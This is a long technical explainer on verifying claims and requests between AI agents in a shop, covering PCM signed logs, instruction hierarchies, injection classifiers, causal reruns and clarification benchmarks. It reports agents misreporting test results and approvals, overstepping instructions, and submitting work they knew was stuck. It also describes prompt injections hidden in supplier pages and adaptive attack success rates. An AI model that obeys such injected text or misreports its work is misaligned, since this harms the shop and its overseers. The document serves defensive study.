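Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, is for checking what an agent says has happened. In its main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A also claims that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from the company's server.

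In plain A2A, B has only A's word for these claims. PCM adds a signing service that A can't control, which holds all the keys and keeps a log that A can't write to. The refund then works as follows:

1. Agent A sends each tool call to the signing service, which records it and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.
2. If a person has to decide, the service requests an answer and records it. This is how Alice's approval enters the log.
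3. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the service. If A runs a tool itself, the service records the result as A's own report.
4. Agent A writes its message to B and attaches the log records that support each claim. The service signs the whole message, so nobody can add or change evidence afterwards.
5. Agent B's program checks the signature and the records, using public keys it obtained in advance. It doesn't have to contact A or the service.

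The log is a Merkle tree. The service computes a short fingerprint of each record, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains, which it signs. Any change to a record would change that last fingerprint, so the change can be detected. To prove that a record is in the log, A needs to supply only about one fingerprint for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a log of a million records.

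Each claim gets one of three results. It is *proven* if a record written by someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the agent claims. It is *unproven* if the agent attached no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the evidence shows less than the agent claimed, such as an attempt to connect to a server the agent said it reached. It is *failed* if the evidence doesn't check out or doesn't support the claim, or if the claim itself breaks the rules. For example, the agent can't claim to have passed a test whose command always reports success.

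Ghosh's demonstration shows how small changes to the message affect the outcome:

| What agent A sends | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The $120 request, with evidence of Alice's approval | Accept | The approval is proven and covers the amount |
| The same, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accept as unproven | B has only A's word about the tests |
| The $120 request, with one record's fingerprint altered | Reject | The fingerprint doesn't match the record |
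| A request for $500, with the same approval | Reject | Alice's limit was $200 |

"Accept as unproven" means that nothing in the message failed a check, but B should treat the unproven part as testimony and not act on it as fact. Keeping this verdict separate from failure protects honest agents that have lost their evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 were accepted as unproven.

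Approvals need an extra check because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. Agent A could name a file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her response as approval for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records, which show what the call was, what the service asked Alice and what she answered. The receiver can also check that the approval covers the current request. An early version left that check to receivers, and a test receiver that relied on the overall verdict accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one.

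### Grants that can only get narrower

Agent A also attaches a grant, which in PCM is a signed record of what the agent may ask for. Alice's grant covers refunds on order 81, up to $200, for one hour. The signing service creates an original grant only after a named person has approved its exact terms. The agent can't approve its own grant, and no original grant can last longer than 24 hours.

Alice's grant doesn't allow A to pass it on. If it did, A could ask the service for a narrower grant for another agent, such as refunds of up to $120 on order 81 for the next half hour. The new grant would have to stay within every original limit, so A couldn't raise the amount to $250 or extend the time beyond Alice's hour. A also couldn't leave out the order number, even if it lowered the amount. The service checks these limits before it signs the new grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain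 of grants again.

The same rule would suit the shop. The refund agent's own limit is $50, so it could give a temporary helper a limit of $30 until Friday, but not $60, however urgent the helper's cases are.

PCM has no way to revoke a grant. If Alice changes her mind after ten minutes, the grant stays valid for the other 50.

### How many false messages it stopped

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real tools, real file changes and recorded approvals. Of these, 712 were false in one of 16 ways, such as invented events, altered records, expired grants or repeated messages. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

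Each of the ten cited evidence that had once been true. In five, the software had passed its tests but failed them after the code changed. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file whose contents it had later replaced. A PCM claim states that something happened, so it can be proven even if a later event has undone the result.

Ghosh also built models of six existing protocols from their specifications and gave them the same messages. Plain A2A, which makes no such checks, served as a baseline.

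| Receiver | False messages accepted, out of 712 | What it mainly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | Nothing |
| A2A with a signed description of the sender | 712 | Nothing |
| uAgents, which signs each message | 702 | Messages meant for another receiver |
| RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests, with checks for repeats | 682 | Many of the repeated messages |
| SCITT, which logs signed statements | 550 | Forged evidence |
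| Verifiable Intent, for payments | 509 | False approvals and grants |
| AP2, for payments | 504 | False approvals and grants |
| PCM | 10 | Everything except outdated evidence |

AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 combined still let 365 false messages through. Signatures and logs alone don't stop an agent from citing a true record to support a false claim. PCM catches this because its rules specify exactly which records support which claim.

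Of the 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. In the two rejected cases, an agent had reached a server but received a "not found" error, which the log recorded as a failure. The checks took about a millisecond per message.

The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests. AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed to show who authorized a purchase, but 450 of the false messages concerned tests, servers and files, which neither protocol is meant to check. Both would have scored better on a benchmark with more false approvals. Ghosh designed PCM, built the reference software and chose the 16 kinds of lie. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 false messages, and Ghosh fixed several of the faults before running an enlarged benchmark. The final figure therefore shows how well PCM handles lies Ghosh had thought of. Ghosh does report that PCM missed two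 targets set in advance, which were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99% of honest claims.

### What the evidence leaves open

PCM moves trust from the agents to the signing service. Anyone who obtains the service's key can forge messages, grants and log records. The service is smaller and easier to protect than a set of agents that read strangers' emails, but it should run under a separate account or on a separate machine.

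A compromised agent can also request anything its grant allows. If a customer is due $120 on order 81, an attacker could have agent A request $200, and PCM would accept the request because Alice's limit is $200. A grant's limit should therefore be as close as possible to the amount due.

Some induced requests need no false claims. When the supplier's hidden text led the supplier agent to ask what the shop pays for kettles, the agent didn't need to claim that anything had happened. If the shop required no evidence for such questions, PCM would accept any that were correctly signed.

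PCM also can't prove that something *didn't* happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. An agent could truthfully cite Alice's approval and leave out the record of a refund already paid on the same order, so the payment program has to search its own records for earlier refunds.

### When a message counts as an instruction

Checks like these run in programs outside the model. Model developers also publish rules for how the model itself should treat messages from other agents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. The October 2025 version puts OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and weak defaults (OpenAI, 2025). Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

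A message's authority therefore depends on how the program delivers it. If the shop's software passes the refund agent's report to the lead agent as a tool result, the lead agent should treat any instructions in it as information, but if the report arrives as a user message, those instructions have a user's authority. A builder could easily send the report as a user message by mistake, because the Model Spec describes the user role partly as a catch-all for data. The shop should deliver reports from subordinate agents as tool results or clearly marked quotations.

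OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it has clearer guidance on authorization and an updated ranking of instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. However, the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions moved from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A lead agent whose messages arrive in the user role could presumably override it too.

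Under Anthropic's constitution, a sender's authority depends on its role in the conversation, whether it is a person or a program. A lead agent's messages can therefore carry the same authority as those from an operator (the business that deploys the model) or a user. The constitution doesn't require Claude to follow instructions from an agent that works for someone else, such as a supplier's sales agent in a negotiation. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it behaves decently, but may treat it with suspicion if it acts in bad faith.

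Applied to the shop, the two sets of rules lead to similar results:

| Message | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agent gives the refund agent a task | An instruction, if the program delivers it as a developer or user message | An instruction |
| The refund agent reports to the lead agent | Information, if it arrives as a tool result | Information |
| The supplier's sales agent tells the supplier agent to order today | Information, if it arrives as a tool result or quotation | Information |
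| A customer's email contains a command | Information, if the program marks it as quoted or untrusted text | Information |

The lead agent can give instructions, but it doesn't have the powers that the manager has kept, so its statement that the manager approved $120 is only a report and doesn't count as the approval itself.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the constitution hardly considers communication between agents. That seems a little harsh, since the constitution does cover lead agents and their subordinates, but it gives no detailed procedure for an approval that passes through several agents. These documents also describe what developers are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated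 AI model guidelines*. The shop shouldn't rely on a model's judgment of who has authority to protect its money.

### Checks a small team can make

The shop can get much of PCM's benefit from an ordinary database, as long as the agents can't edit it.

The server should check the sender's account ID on every channel, including new ones, and ignore display names. The manager should also agree in advance on a second way to confirm their identity, such as a call to a known phone number. Then, if someone claims that the manager's chat account has been stolen, the shop can check without using that account. Similarly, if a supplier announces a new bank account, the shop should call the number already in its records, not the one in the announcement.

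When a request says that something happened, the receiver should check the original record where it can. For example, the lead agent can check the warehouse system to see whether the espresso machine arrived. The programs that run the agents' tools should write results directly to a log and label anything that comes only from an agent as that agent's report. If there is no record of an event, the receiver should treat it as unproven rather than false, because the warehouse may be late in scanning the parcel.

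Evidence also needs a date. Ghosh recommends that receivers set a maximum age for evidence and measure it from the oldest record, because a sender can always add newer records. If the receiver knows when something last changed, it should refuse evidence from before the change. For the shop, the simplest rule is to read the order again just before paying.

The shop can keep its authorization grants in a table. The manager can cancel a row in this table at any time, unlike a PCM grant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user may do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and changes of access. The shop's standing grant for refunds up to $50 is looser than that, so its program should at least enforce the limit on every payment. It should also mark each one-off approval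 as used so that an agent can't use it twice.

Suppose the refund agent now asks the lead agent to have $120 sent to a different card:

| What the refund agent states | What the lead agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The espresso machine arrived on 22 December | The warehouse scanned it in that day | Proven |
| The customer's old card has expired | Only the customer's email mentions this | Unproven |
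| The manager approved $120 to the new card | The stored approval names the old card | Failed |

The payment program should refuse this payment even if the lead agent finds the explanation convincing.

These checks require trusting whoever runs the database, since an administrator could alter a record without leaving a trace. That is probably acceptable in a shop where the manager controls the server. If the supplier agent belonged to an outside firm, the shop couldn't inspect that firm's database or know who had edited it, so signed evidence would be worth the extra work.

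## Judging whether a request is suspicious and what to do about it

The supplier agent's question about kettle prices would pass every check of who sent it and whether its facts are correct, so the lead agent has to judge whether the question makes sense for the task and what could happen to the answer.

### Six questions about one request

The supplier agent wrote, "What do we pay our other kettle suppliers per unit? I need this to judge a new offer." Before anyone answers, the lead agent or the manager can work through six questions:

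1. Does the task need this? Only in part. The manager wants the cheapest source for 200 kettles, so somebody has to compare the new offer with the current price, but it doesn't have to be the supplier agent.
2. Could the agent find it itself? No, because the prices are in the manager's files. That fits an honest question, but it also fits an attack, since an attacker has no need to involve the manager to get something the agent already has.
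3. What had the agent read just before asking? The log shows a new supplier's price page. The agent had to read that page to do its job, but the page's owner would also profit from the answer.
4. Would the agent have asked without that material? Nobody can tell from the request, but the shop can run the agent again and see.
5. Where could the answer go? The agent emails suppliers, including the one whose page it has just read.
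6. Does the wording press for haste or secrecy? No. Pressure would be a reason to check, but a calm tone is no reason to trust. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give an example of an injection that reads like a routine procedure for new staff. It directs the agent to send all of a company's chat messages to an outside address, and it got past a detector called PromptArmor.

The answers to questions 1, 3 and 5 are enough reason to hold back the prices for now, although none of them proves an attack. Software can help answer questions 3 and 4, or look for the malicious text directly.

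### Tracking what the agent has read

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, for example as "untrusted" or "confidential", and the label follows the data wherever it goes. Once a model has read an untrusted page, whatever it writes from that material also counts as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule so that an attacker can't remove the label by having a model rewrite the text. The question about prices would keep the page's label, however innocent its wording. The message server could then refuse to send confidential prices to any agent that has read untrusted text and can email outsiders.

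The rule has to be strict because nobody can see which words on the page influenced the question. But labels are added and never removed, so by the end of a morning nearly everything in the shop might count as untrusted. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem, known as label creep, with five agents and tasks of 20 tool calls. The simulation tracked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted text can spread in the same way. When four of the 20 calls were marked sensitive, the share of calls that ended up labelled was about five percentage points higher if everything went through a central agent, as it does in the shop, than if agents were linked directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no layout prevented it.

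The shop therefore also needs a way to remove labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a person's authorization, or a signature from a known source, could justify a looser label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) involves a person only when a proposed action would break a rule about labelled data, so a label alone doesn't create work for the manager.

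*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a stricter design, CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the data it handles. The agent plans before it reads anything from outside. In tests by He and colleagues, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 58% without protection. A supplier agent that had to plan its whole comparison before seeing an offer would probably struggle too.

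### Running the agent again

AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused an action. For the price question, it would work like this:

1. The supplier agent proposes a tool call that would send the question.
2. A second model rewrites the pages the agent has read. It keeps the facts but weakens anything that sounds like a command, so "You should ask what the shop pays" becomes "The text states that the agent should ask what the shop pays."
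3. The agent repeats this one step with the same task and the same past actions, but with the rewritten pages.
4. If the same call appears again, it goes ahead. If the agent calls the same tool with different details, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the task. If the agent doesn't call that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the original call and warns the agent.

The past actions stay the same so that any difference is likely to come from the rewriting. The actual task still uses the original pages, because a rewritten page might lose a price or a delivery date.

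The quantity behind this test is the control effect of the outside text on a call:

control effect = log P(call | original text) − log P(call | weakened text).

Suppose the agent asks about prices in 80% of runs with the original page and 10% with the weakened one. The control effect is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, so the page probably caused the question. If the figures were 80% and 70%, the effect would be only 0.13. AttriGuard relies on a single rerun instead of calculating these probabilities, because many model providers don't reveal them.

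*AgentSentry* (2026) also reruns the agent with its principal's request masked. If the supplier agent still asks for prices without a task that involves them, the page is the likely cause.

With AttriGuard in place, attacks with fixed wording succeeded in close to 0% of cases. He and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. They succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama 3.3 70B, while the other defences in this test failed in 25% to 82% of cases. These are older models, and current ones may behave differently. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time. It also blocked some legitimate calls, and without an attack, Llama completed 54% of its tasks with AttriGuard, compared with 60% without it.

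The method has two weaknesses in the shop. It checks only tool calls, so it would miss a question the agent typed at the end of its turn. An honest agent comparing offers might also ask about current prices whatever the page contained. The rerun would then correctly show that the page hadn't caused the question, but the answer could still reach the supplier.

### Classifiers for injected instructions

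A classifier scores how likely a page or tool result is to contain injected instructions. Classifiers are easy to add, but some raise many false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tried fifteen of them on harmless tool results from two sets of simulated agent tasks and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One of them, PIGuard, flagged the message "Password updated" and would have stopped 60% of the tasks in one set.

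Detectors that scored well on one kind of text often did poorly on another. With its threshold set to give 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in one set of agent tasks. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text agents read, caught 82% in that set and 100% in the other. The shop should test any detector on its own order records and supplier pages before relying on a published score.

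In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair differed only in whether they contained an injection, and most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it raised false alarms on 14% to 15% of clean pages. A small detector trained on the pairs raised them on 1% to 7%, depending on the page format.

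In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when its only job was to classify it. The shop should therefore run the classifier as a separate step that can block a page, instead of relying on the agent to ignore injections it can recognize.

All these detection rates are for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also let a program revise each failed injection in response to what the agent did, with up to 64 attempts per task. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, from under 1% to 65% against GPT-5.5, and from under 1% to 95% against Kimi K2.

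Attackers can also reword text to get past a classifier. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), rewording raised the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed from 59% to 99%, and the share that ProtectAI v2 missed from 65% to 87%. Rewording also made the attacks less effective, so only 15% both got past Prompt Guard 2 and succeeded.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop's agents send 1,000 requests, and attackers induced 5 of them. A detector catches 90% of the induced requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average it flags 4.5 induced requests and 49.75 honest ones, about 54 in all, so only 8% of the flagged requests are induced. In general,

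share of flags that are right = rd / [rd + (1 − r)f],

where r is the share of requests that attackers induced, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Because honest requests are so common, even a small f produces more alarms than the attacks do.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report a similar result for a detector that ranked an attacked session above an honest one 88% of the time. If attackers had taken over 2% of sessions, the detector would have raised about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Published tests tend to hide this problem because attacks are so common in them. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of the better detector's flags were right when one input in ten was an injection,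 43% when one in 100 was, and 7% when one in 1,000 was.

A second check on the flagged requests can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the shop acts only when both agree:

| Checks | Induced requests flagged, of 5 | Honest requests flagged, of 995 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
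| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.1 | 24.9 | 14% |

Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and a slower review of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. If 5 actions in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise the share of flags that were correct from about 5% to 51%. This estimate is rough because the 6.6% and 17% figures come from just 52 cases.

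Checks often make the same mistakes because they have learned from similar examples and the same inputs are hard for them to classify. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that detectors' errors were concentrated but not identical. Chen and colleagues found a large overlap in the weaknesses of seven agents when they adapted their attacks to each one separately. Attacks succeeded against all seven on 28% of the tasks, compared with about 12% expected if the agents' weaknesses had been unrelated. About nine in ten of the tasks with a successful attack on Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, also had a successful attack on each of the other six.

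A second check is therefore more useful if it examines different evidence from the first. The shop could use a classifier on the supplier's page and a rerun to test what caused the question. Two classifiers reading the same page would be more likely to both miss the same attack.

### Why the information can matter more than the score

The expected loss from answering is the chance that an attacker induced the request multiplied by the loss if the attacker gets the answer. If a check would reliably reveal an attack and costs $5 (ten minutes of the manager's time), it is worth doing when the expected loss is above $5.

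With the detector from the 1,000 requests, the chance that a flagged request is induced is 8.3%. For an unflagged request it is 0.05%. The losses below are illustrative:

| Request | Flagged? | Loss if induced | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which return policy applies to an order | Yes | $5 | $0.41 | No |
| What the shop pays for kettles | Yes | $2,000 | $166 | Yes |
| What the shop pays for kettles | No | $2,000 | $1.06 | No |
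| A copy of the customer database | No | $50,000 | $26 | Yes |

The request for the database looks far less suspicious than the one about the return policy, but it is the one worth checking.

The third row is right only if the detector works as well as expected. If attackers adapted and the detector caught only 10% of induced requests, the chance that an unflagged request was induced would be 0.47%. The expected loss from the price question would then be about $9.50, so the manager should check it after all. For information this valuable, a fixed rule is safer than relying on a low score.

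*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates a similar policy. Reviewing only severe actions had no effect, because other rules had already blocked them. Sending a reviewer the permitted actions that untrusted text had influenced cut the success rate of attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, and average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. This required 0.57 reviews per honest task, which is a lot of interruptions. The reviewer was also simulated, so the shop can't assume that a busy manager would do as well.

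### People and lead agents as judges

People can be very poor at judging whether a request is suspicious. Anthropic found that paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a study, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

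Claude Code's auto mode performs less well when it isn't clear what the user has allowed. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many were file edits, which auto mode allows inside a project without sending them to the classifier.

Results against attackers also depend on the test. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote synthetic attacks for auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the result reflects the models more than auto mode. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model.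 When Chen and colleagues tuned theirs against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacks succeeded in almost a third of the tasks.

A lead agent may also trust a subordinate because of a label. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of a lead model and the program that runs it. In each task, the lead agent could consult four subordinate agents, one of which had a risky goal. Even when another agent contradicted the risky advice, the lead agent acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. When the lead agent had consulted all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

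The researchers then swapped the labels showing which subordinates belonged to the lead agent's own model family. The share of tasks in which the lead agent obtained the risky agent's response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%, although nothing about that response justified more trust. These lead agents were choosing whose advice to follow rather than judging requests for information, but the same bias could make a lead agent too willing to grant requests from a subordinate labeled as part of its own model family.

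With one lead model, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, while proving the labels were genuine increased the final harm under all three programs. The shop's server still has to verify senders, but it can hide the brand of the sender's model from the lead agent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic later added an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. The CEO refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

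Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many of the same blind spots. Neither objected to a contract on the future price of onions, for example, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. A fixed procedure worked better. Claudius's quotes became more realistic once it had to look up prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. The models in this experiment are now old, but the shop could still run its lead agent on a different model from its subordinates and give it the six questions as a required checklist.

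Mao and colleagues' results support using a different model. The lead agent still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from an agent in its own model family, compared with 3.3% after one from another family. Early correction also worked better, with the risk spreading in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards.

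The lead agent can apply the same questions to every request without getting tired, so it should do the first check. The manager should get the few requests that could cause a large loss, together with the evidence. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

### Choosing a response

The lead agent doesn't have to choose between sending the prices and treating the supplier agent as compromised. It has six possible responses:

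| Response | What it would mean for the price question | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Send the three prices | The answer would do little harm in the wrong hands |
| Answer less | "Send me the offers and I'll compare them with what we pay" | The task needs a result but not the data behind it |
| Ask back | "Which offer can't you judge, and where did you find it?" | The request is vague, and the lead agent can check the reply |
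| Confirm by a separate route | Have a different model compare the offers without access to the supplier's page | The possible loss is large, and independent evidence exists |
| Refuse with a reason | "You don't need our current prices to collect offers" | The task has no use for the information |
| Pause the agent and examine what it read | Stop the supplier agent and inspect the hidden text on the page | There is evidence of an injection, or the agent keeps pushing after refusals |

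For the price question, the best first response is to share less information. The supplier agent can collect the offers and the lead agent can compare them, so an attacker doesn't learn what the shop pays. This barely hinders an honest agent. Meanwhile, the lead agent can have the page examined.

Questioning an agent about its request helps only when the lead agent can verify the facts in the answer. "Why do you need this?" is a poor test because a compromised model can make up a convincing justification, as He and colleagues warn. If the agent names an offer and a page, the lead agent can open both to check the answer.

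A refusal should explain what the agent can do instead but not how the shop detected the problem. Chen and colleagues' attacks improved by using feedback from failed attempts, and the supplier agent might repeat the lead agent's explanation in an email to the supplier. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code returns a reason and tells the agent to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

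The shop should reserve pausing for stronger evidence because most flagged agents are honest. At 15 minutes each, investigating the 50 or so honest requests flagged among the 1,000 would take the manager more than 12 hours. Meanwhile, the agents would be idle, customers would wait for refunds, and the shop might lose offers that were about to expire. An honest agent whose request is refused may also guess instead of asking again. If the shop paused agents too quickly, an attacker could stop them from working by planting obviously malicious text.

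False alarms also add up over a long job. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector set to flag 5% of an honest agent's calls flagged at least one call in 59% of the agent's runs. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends the call for review. But pausing the agent at every flag would interrupt more than half of the honest runs, so pausing needs a much stricter threshold than reviewing.

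A system can keep an agent's work even when pausing the agent is justified. When a helper agent's actions look suspicious at the end of a task, auto mode passes on the helper's results with a warning. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes the injected text, masks the reasoning that may have come from it, and lets the agent continue with its original task. The shop could do the same by giving the supplier agent a clean copy of the offer and deleting the question about prices from its notes. The shop should also check which messages the agent sent after first opening the page, since the supplier may already have received other information.

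## Testing the channel and watching it in use

Checking each part of the channel separately may not show whether the whole works, so the shop also has to find out whether the agents ask when they should, whether answers arrive in time, and whether an attacker can get anything through.

### Six measures

Suppose the shop gives its agents 100 test tasks, of which 40 lack a fact that only a principal can supply. The agents ask a question in 50 of the tasks, and 30 of those questions are necessary.

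Precision is the share of questions asked that were necessary, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of necessary questions that the agents asked, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The agents therefore asked 20 unnecessary questions and missed 10 necessary ones.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67% here. F1 gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although a missed question can take more of the shop manager's time than an unnecessary one. Agents with 75% precision and 60% recall would have the same F1, but they would ask 32 questions and miss 16. Assume, as before, that a question takes the manager two minutes and a wrong decision takes 30, and that an agent that doesn't ask guesses right half the time. The original agents would then take 250 minutes of the manager's time, and the agents that ask less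 would take 304.

Four more measures cover what happens after an agent asks:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | From when the server stores the request to when the agent receives the answer | It leaves out requests that nobody answered |
| Expired requests | The share that reach their deadline without an answer | Very long deadlines make it look low |
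| Induced requests answered | The share of planted requests that get what the attacker wanted | A lead agent that refuses everything scores zero |
| Honest requests refused | The share of genuine requests that the principal turns down | A lead agent that answers everything scores zero |

An average is a poor summary of time to answer. If nine answers take five minutes each and one takes three days, the average is over seven hours but the median is five minutes. The shop should record the median and the slowest tenth of answers.

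The server can't measure recall, because a question that no agent asks leaves no entry in its log. To measure it, the shop has to create tasks with known gaps, as benchmarks do.

### How well current agents ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks that models could already solve and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts in each. Agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a fact only when the agent asked for it. Without that colleague, the reference models could solve at most 5% of the tasks, so guessing rarely worked.

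Most gaps appear only after work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

In April 2026, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The December ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, has much higher scores:

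| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The margins of error are four to six points, so the top three are too close to rank. The scores are probably still the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts, because GPT-5.4's score has barely changed, but the ranking has no label for the measure. Claude Opus 4.6's score has risen from 24% to 38%, so part of the improvement since April may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test. But the best model now scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same list.

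A high score doesn't show that a model asks sparingly, because the simulated colleague is always available and an agent can solve a task after any number of irrelevant questions. The instructions also tell the agent that a colleague is there to help, and the shop would have to tell its own agent the same.

The program and instructions around a model can matter as much as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding agents. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of them with its default settings and 53% after the researchers added a tool for asking and told it that it would fail unless it asked. Similar changes raised Claude Code with Opus 4.7 only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code improved more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from existing code. In the shop, a rule like that would also stop agents from searching before they ask, so it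 could raise recall but lower precision.

### What the failures look like

Some agents don't notice that they are missing information. In the April tests, GPT models mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Other agents notice the problem but carry on, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 45% of one class of its failures, when it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work.

Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a rule nobody has mentioned. Huang, Li and colleagues (*AM-Bench*, 2026) ran 48 tasks a total of 20,160 times, with different information left out or made vague. When the instructions omitted a restriction, agents finished 77.5% of the runs, about the same share as with full instructions, but broke the restriction in every run they finished. That is a harsh standard, since the agents couldn't know the rule, but they seldom asked. The researchers estimate that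 answering the questions they did ask would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%. The shop can't count on the refund agent to ask whether it has a spending limit, so the instructions should state the limit.

High stakes don't reliably make agents ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that when agents had vague instructions for running software systems, signs of how much damage an action could do only weakly affected whether they overstepped those instructions.

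When agents do ask, they often ask about the wrong thing. In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the simulated user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not raise its average task completion on these users' requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

An agent can also get the right answer and misuse it. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks that required a clarification, an approval or a report that something was impossible. Some agents sent several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong questions. Others followed the reply but forgot part of the original task. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks and asked all the necessary questions.

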